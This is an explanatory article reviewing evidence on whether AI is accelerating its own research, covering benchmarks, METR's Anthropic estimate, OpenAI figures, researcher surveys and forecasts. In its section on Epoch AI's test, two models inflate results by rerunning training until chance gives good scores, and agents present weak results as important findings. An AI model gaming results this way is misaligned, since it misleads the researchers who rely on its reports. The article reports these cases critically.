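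His point about scaling laws holds up better. The acceleration in benchmark scores is consistent with a smooth relation between computing power and a model's errors, because a smooth fall in errors can produce a steep rise in success on long tasks. He is also still right that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. The pace of progress seems to have risen twice, first with reasoning models and again in 2026, and it may now level off.

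El Louadi also argued that companies were achieving progress by using ever larger amounts of computing power and data. Time horizons, the Epoch index and counts of solved problems do not adjust for these increases, so they can show that AI is improving faster, but not whether AI's contribution to its own development is the reason.

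## Evidence from AI doing AI research

Good's and Bostrom's arguments both depend on AI improving AI, so the most direct test is what AI systems achieve when they do AI research. Outside researchers have given AI systems research tasks under controlled conditions, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released figures on their own work.

Researchers have clearly observed AI doing useful parts of AI research. This help does not automatically make research faster, because people may spend the time they save on checking the AI's work. Researchers have probably observed faster research at one company, though they disagree about how much of the gain comes from AI. An intelligence explosion would also require each speed-up to produce a larger one, which nobody has observed.

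### Choosing experiments

AI research requires both programming and what researchers call taste, the ability to choose good problems, design experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI designs and interprets experiments when someone else has chosen the problem. They wrote eight new tasks, on subjects such as selecting training data for a language model, and gave them to 20 AI models and 24 human experts. The experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

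The models and the experts each described an experiment, had an AI coding agent write the code and run it, and used the reported result to decide what to try next. They all used the same coding agent, so differences in programming skill could not affect the comparison. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of computing on a single graphics processor, or after five days.

Jaffe and Sherburn scored the models by how efficiently they used computing time. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model is twice as efficient. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison uses the best human attempt at each task, but only about three experts tried each one, so Opus 5.5 beat a good expert but not necessarily the best in the field. It also cost less, averaging $282 per attempt against $9,123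 for the experts, including their pay.

The efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can be real because extra experiments improve the result less and less towards the end of an attempt. For example, if an expert scores 90 after 20 hours and 100 after 40, a model that is always 10 points ahead reaches 100 in half the time. It therefore counts as twice as efficient, but its score after 40 hours is only 10% higher.

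Efficiency is the more important measure if a shortage of computing power limits research. A model that chooses experiments twice as well as an expert gets as much from its chips as the expert would from chips twice as fast. Models can also get by with fewer experiments by thinking for longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments instead of waiting for results, it became about 1.4 times as efficient and cost 53% more, though the data are also consistent with no gain in efficiency.

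The tasks were easier to measure than most research because the models could get a reliable score within minutes. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts never worked with the scoring method hidden. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

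None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified, and none of the experts' submissions, contained a component new to the literature. Most of the experts and the better models combined known methods. The test therefore cannot show whether people are better than machines at inventing new methods.

### Discovering something new

Epoch AI tested invention more directly by asking two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to develop a new training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics processors and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared their results with a human technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In that technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

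GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain over an existing method, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. A more generous calculation raises Sol's figure to 35%, but its technique made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied it from earlier work.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". People would have to check such work closely, which would use up some of the time AI saves. Two newer models, which had probably trained on the paper, did better but still fell short of the human result, so having the right idea was only part of the difficulty.

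Epoch AI judged the models against a single published success. Human researchers try many ideas that never lead to a paper, so a typical team starting from the same point might also have failed to match it. The models' failure to match one good recent discovery therefore doesn't show how they compare with an average researcher.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent on entire research questions, taken from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of credit for using AI models and more for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would. They gave one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

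The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed approaches close to those of the human authors. But they tested their ideas on small datasets they had assembled or generated themselves, and presented the weak negative results as important findings. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours. When automated reviewers criticized the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research, and they finished with more than half of their credit unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways when Kirgis and colleagues gave it one of the two questions.

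The human reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Any such bias probably did not decide the outcome, because the agents' own automated reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds either. The small number of papers is a bigger limitation. Two failures show that these agents are not reliable researchers, but an agent that succeeded on a third of its papers would still fail on two in a row almost half the time.

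TasteVal also tested Opus 4.8, which was 0.84 times as efficient as the experts, well within the margin of error. So the same model came close to experts when it had a fixed problem and a clear score, but produced work far below conference standard when it had to decide for itself what would answer a question. The results differ largely because the tests set different kinds of task, not only because Opus 5.5 is newer.

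Part of the difficulty may be judging which experiments are worth running. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six leading models propose 415 experiments based on seven recent papers and rank them. AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but Kanke could not show that the experiment a model ranked first was better than the one it had written first. Anthropic built a similar test from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and models were worse than human researchers at picking the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Even people agreed with the test's answers only 77% of the time, so the standard itself is rather vague.

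### Faster progress at Anthropic

None of these tests shows whether a whole company's research is going faster. The best evidence of that is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did up to October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

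The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's scores understated its earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is too high, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

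The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons mainly on such tasks too, so their results are not independent evidence of whether AI is improving as quickly at open-ended research.

Faster progress could have causes other than AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, so if the pace has risen from 1 to 2, it would be about 1.2 without AI's contribution. METR is very unsure of the 80% figure and thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

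But companies also use computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had good reason to give them more computing power to test their ideas. One formula for the combined effect is

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

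where research labor includes the work of both people and AI. If AI doubles the amount of labor and the company doubles computing power to match, progress goes twice as fast. If only labor doubles, progress goes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. AI's labor would then explain 46% of the speed-up, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

This argument depends on what Anthropic had reason to do, so a record of how much computing power its researchers used would be better evidence. Still, the distinction matters for an intelligence explosion, because only the acceleration that comes from AI's own work could keep itself going.

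METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take this conclusion largely on trust. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it, so seeing it might not settle the matter.

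### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which is met if the company either observes or expects one. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in a public risk report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less definite private version of the report, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

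METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

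The announcement is partly a forecast, so it doesn't count as a second observation alongside METR's. Anthropic's staff have better data than anyone outside the company, which gives their forecast some weight, but a company that is raising money also benefits when investors expect rapid progress. Even if Anthropic had met the threshold on observed progress alone, this would have shown that the pace was high, not that it would keep rising.

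### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI measures the individual tasks that its researchers hand to AI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

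Doubling an agent's success rate can much more than double the net time it saves. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. At a success rate of 23%, the agent saves an average of 41 minutes, or 11 after subtracting the half hour. At 46%, it saves 83 minutes, or 53 after the same subtraction. If the agent succeeded less than a sixth of the time, using it would take more time than it saved.

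The success rate also depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. The figures understate the agents' improvement if researchers gave them harder tasks in October than in March, and overstate it if researchers learned to choose tasks that agents do well.

The Rundown AI points out several limits of the earlier figures OpenAI published in September. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention, and the success rates left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. In August, researchers who ran experiments ran more of them on average than in any month since January 2025. But they also had more computing power, and OpenAI had no comparison group to show how much of the increase came from AI. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, the agents mostly wrote code, monitored runs and fixed problems, and did little high-level planning.

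OpenAI has also reported a case of one model improving another. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from fairly vague instructions. Kirgis and colleagues write that, by OpenAI's account, this saved researchers several weeks. Sol was doing AI research, but Good's argument requires a machine to design one better than itself, and Luna was a smaller model than Sol.

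When companies measure how much AI helps their employees, they may rely on the employees' own estimates, which can be badly wrong. In a randomized trial, METR (2025) found that software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it made them faster. That result is now old, and later data from METR (2026) suggest that newer models do speed developers up. But the trials have become less reliable because some developers leave out tasks they are unwilling to do without AI, including many where AI would help most. METR (2026) also considered an Anthropic staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing.

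Counting the code that a company produces avoids this problem, but it may overstate research progress. A commenter on a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, says that AI lets their team test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before. If research works the same way, a large rise in code or experiments could bring a much smaller rise in useful discoveries.

### Whether each speed-up produces a larger one

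METR's estimate compares two periods, so it can show only one change of pace. In the invented example below, three companies each progress at a pace of 1 until year 1, when their pace doubles to 2.

| Year | One speed-up, then a steady pace | Equal speed-ups | Each speed-up 1.2 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 6.4 |
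| 5 | 2 | 6 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 10.9 |

The evidence from Anthropic extends to roughly year 1, when all three companies look the same. If measurements were exact, one more year of data would show whether the pace had settled. But if each yearly estimate is as uncertain as METR's 1.9, two estimates have to differ by a factor of about 1.55 before chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The pace of the company in the last column rises by a factor of 1.6 between years 1 and 2, so one more yearly estimate would distinguish it from the company with a steady pace only about half the time. Two more would do so almost every time.

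It takes much longer to tell whether the speed-ups are growing. The company with equal speed-ups also gets faster every year, and by year 3 its pace is 4, compared with 4.6 for the company whose speed-ups compound. Their paces do not differ by a factor of 1.55 until year 6, after five further observations. Researchers could measure more often than once a year, but each estimate would then rely on fewer new models and would probably be less accurate. They would also have to rule out purchases of computing power as the cause.

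Researchers can also estimate how strong the feedback is now. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that research productivity rises 9% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than the 15% they thought necessary. Jaffe and Sherburn add that better-chosen experiments get more from the same computing power, a benefit this estimate leaves out. In TasteVal, efficiency has risen by roughly 15% per point since December 2025.

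With this addition, the feedback would be strong enough across most of the range of values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, if AI did all of a company's research. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, it would be strong enough only in the upper half of that range. If experiments took more than about 30% of spending, it would be too weak across the whole range.

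Jaffe and Sherburn do not present this as a forecast. The calculation assumes that r, the returns to research, is about 1, and that gains on small, quickly scored tasks carry over to the much larger experiments at leading companies. Because those companies still rely on many human researchers and very large experiments, the feedback from AI improving their AI research is, on these figures, probably too weak to sustain itself today. It would get stronger as AI took over more of the remaining work.

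## What researchers and forecasters expect

Nobody has yet measured whether AI's contribution to its own development will become strong enough to sustain itself, so forecasts rely partly on judgement. Some expert forecasts are about when AI will match people, and others are about how fast progress will go afterwards. Only the second kind bears directly on Bostrom's claim.

### Surveys of AI researchers

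*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey, conducted more than a decade ago, of when experts expected human-level AI and superintelligence. The median respondent gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. This forecast is compatible with anything from a fast takeoff to a slow one.

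Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her co-authors asked more precise questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023. They surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, and defined human-level AI strictly, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Far fewer people answered the questions about an intelligence explosion than took part in the surveys, because each person saw only some of the questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the median answers.

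| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| People who rated the explosion argument | 232 | 386 | 299 |
| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |
| Chance of AI vastly better than people 2 years after human level | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of the same 30 years after human level | 50% | 60% | 60% |

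The typical respondent in 2023 thought vastly superhuman AI would probably arrive within 30 years of human-level AI, but very probably not within two years. In Bostrom's terms, this is closer to a slow takeoff than a moderate one. The answer is also cautious, because machines meeting the strict definition would already be better than people at AI research. But the question covered all professions, including manual ones, so someone who expected a rapid explosion in software might still have given a low probability.

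Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which respondents gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047, while their answers about what would follow stayed the same. The 2023 figures record opinion from before the first reasoning models and nearly all the evidence of AI doing AI research.

### How wording and the choice of respondents affect the answers

Grace and her co-authors asked about the argument that if AI systems did "nearly all research and development", technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. This assumes that AI can take over research, which many critics doubt. A respondent could also agree with the argument while expecting a single tenfold speed-up that then levels off, which would not be an explosion.

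*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the full breakdown of answers from 2016. Of those who rated the argument, 12% called it quite likely to be correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. These results can be summarized as half the respondents giving it at least an even chance, or as only 29% thinking it likely and half thinking it unlikely. The middle answer is also a natural choice for someone who has never thought about the question, so a median of 41–60% may partly reflect a lack of firm opinion.

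Small changes in wording greatly changed forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Thorstad notes that the median respondent in 2016 gave it an even chance of arriving within 40 years. When the researchers asked instead about the "full automation of labor", meaning machines that could do every occupation rather than every task, the median was 100 years. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the two answers should have been about the same. If a change of wording can add 60 years, a median of 10% for a hypothetical event after human-level AI is not very reliable either.

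The answers also depend on who gives them. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) compares two groups surveyed in 2019. A new sample of machine learning researchers gave human-level AI an even chance by 2060, while a group who had also answered in 2016 gave 2076, up from 2062 in the earlier survey. The repeat respondents had become more cautious, but the new respondents gave almost the same date as new respondents had in 2016. In Grace's surveys, about five in six of the researchers invited did not take part, and nobody knows whether they were more or less skeptical than those who did.

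### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which automated research leads to superintelligence. Its members regularly update their forecasts, and in 2026 they moved them earlier. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their timelines had shortened only slightly further by August.

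Their views changed sharply in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would rather rely on entirely for research than employ the best human researchers without any AI, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Together, these forecasts imply that the group thinks it quite likely that the second event would follow the first within months.

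METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic was their largest single reason. They divide that doubled pace by the 1.2 expected without AI and calculate that AI multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7. The most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

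| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in AI's benefit to research per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Use the group's full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

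The first four methods extend trends without modeling how automation would speed up later progress. They forecast an arrival date, so their agreement adds little support for an explosion afterwards. The full model includes this feedback, but it gives a later date if it must also match an estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May.

A result this surprising could mean that the August model was wrong or that the new estimate is too high. At the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of about 1.2 instead of 1.7. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote quickly and may have made errors, but think it very unlikely that any would overturn their main conclusions.

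### Patel and the comparison with mathematics

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, announced a similar change of mind three days later. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He calls the second stage superintelligence, although his standard is lower than Bostrom's.

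Patel cites METR's estimate and Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February, but bases much of the argument on AI's sudden success in mathematics. AI systems solve well-defined problems by persisting and by combining ideas from different fields. Patel thinks this will matter even more in AI research, because AI companies mainly want methods that work, whereas mathematicians want to understand their subject. For example, many researchers had already identified the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, before its publication in 2017. An AI researcher told Patel that someone could have invented it two years earlier.

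One critic objected that improving a score requires first choosing a good measure, and that turning vague goals into measurable ones is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods developed for one task have also often worked on many others, as the transformer did after its inventors designed it to improve translation.

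Patel's argument is a good reply to the claim that AI research cannot be scored, but a clear score may not be enough. The models in Epoch AI's test of invention had one and still fell far short of the human result. The argument also supports the arrival of automated research better than it supports what Patel expects to follow. Patel expects automated research to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year, but that depends on the returns to research and the supply of computing power, and success in mathematics is little evidence about either.

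Other specialists also expect rapid change but give different odds. Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that AI progress would be smooth, sees a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow a government within a year if nothing slows development, according to the podcast episode *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Three researchers from smaller AI companies had already discussed the question on the same podcast in September. All three found a tenfold rise in AI researchers' productivity within two years credible, according to 张's Chinese news report on the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. Asked what might have prevented an explosion by 2036, Charlie O'Neill suggested that further progress might need a fundamentally new method that existing AI could not invent.

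### Erdil's reasons for doubt

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, worked on the estimates of research returns for chess and other software. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

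Erdil gives the reasons most fully in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), some of which concern how long AI will take to replace people. Erdil does not expect AI research to be much easier to automate than other computer work, because researchers work in messy surroundings and do much more than write code and interpret experiments. AI's speed advantage also shrinks as tasks become more like ordinary work. Erdil estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at research tasks with many steps.

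Automating all such work would therefore take a great deal of computing power. If a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, all of NVIDIA's data center chips at the end of 2024 matched about four million brains. Erdil calculated that in 20 years, falling prices and spending of $10 trillion a year could provide about ten times the computing power of all human brains. The need for so much computing power is a reason to expect the whole economy to change slowly, but it matters less for an explosion inside one company, which would need to replace thousands of researchers rather than billions of workers.

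Erdil also expects that once AI can do the research, shortages of computing power and real-world data will stop an explosion driven by software alone, however many machine researchers a company has. Many important improvements also work only in very large models, so a company whose computing power stopped growing might soon stop finding them. The finding that most past efficiency gains depended on scale supports this concern.

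In 2025 Erdil called these arguments "not very strong" and thought that, if they failed, a software explosion was about as likely as not. At the time, Erdil gave a chance of about 10% over a decade for a tenfold acceleration with little growth in computing power. Erdil's 2026 figure is for a different event, so the two are not directly comparable, but Erdil too seems to have moved towards expecting an explosion. Erdil also considers a broader explosion plausible, in which AI automates much of the economy, which then supplies more chips and data. That would resemble the gradual revolution Hanson expected, though growth could still become extremely fast.

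### What opinion can show

Expert agreement is weak evidence that a mechanism works, especially when the experts rely on the same data. Lifland and colleagues cite METR's estimate, and so does Patel, who also thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for help with the essay. If METR's figure is too high, both forecasts are probably wrong in the same direction. Treating them as independent evidence for an explosion would therefore count much of the same data twice.

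Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements about whether AI will transform society depend more on beliefs about the history of technology than on technical facts. They describe how the historian Henry Adams extended the growth trend in coal extraction to human thought and predicted in 1909 that progress would approach infinity by 2025. Their argument fits Erdil and Kokotajlo, who disagree despite knowing the same public evidence. But it doesn't explain why several forecasters changed their minds within weeks of METR's report, since their views of history presumably hadn't changed.

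The gap between Erdil and Kokotajlo is also smaller than it may seem. To move from 20% to 50%, someone would only need evidence that is four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it is not. Erdil finds the objection that proponents lack evidence strong enough to bet against an explosion before 2029, but not to dismiss the possibility. Thorstad goes much further and holds that it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, though Thorstad has a more extreme hypothesis in mind.

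Erdil has said the main unanswered questions are how complex a researcher's job is and how well additional thinking can replace computing power and data. The answers could change minds on either side. *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), by researchers at Forethought, argues for publishing the AI companies' internal data.

The coming year will test some of the forecasts. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. For the same year, Erdil expects robots that fold laundry at about human speed and AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large online video game store. If no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, this will count against the AI Futures Project's dates but reveal little about what such a machine would do. If one does arrive and progress barely speeds up over the following year, Kokotajlo's forecast of an intelligence explosion will probably have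 been wrong.
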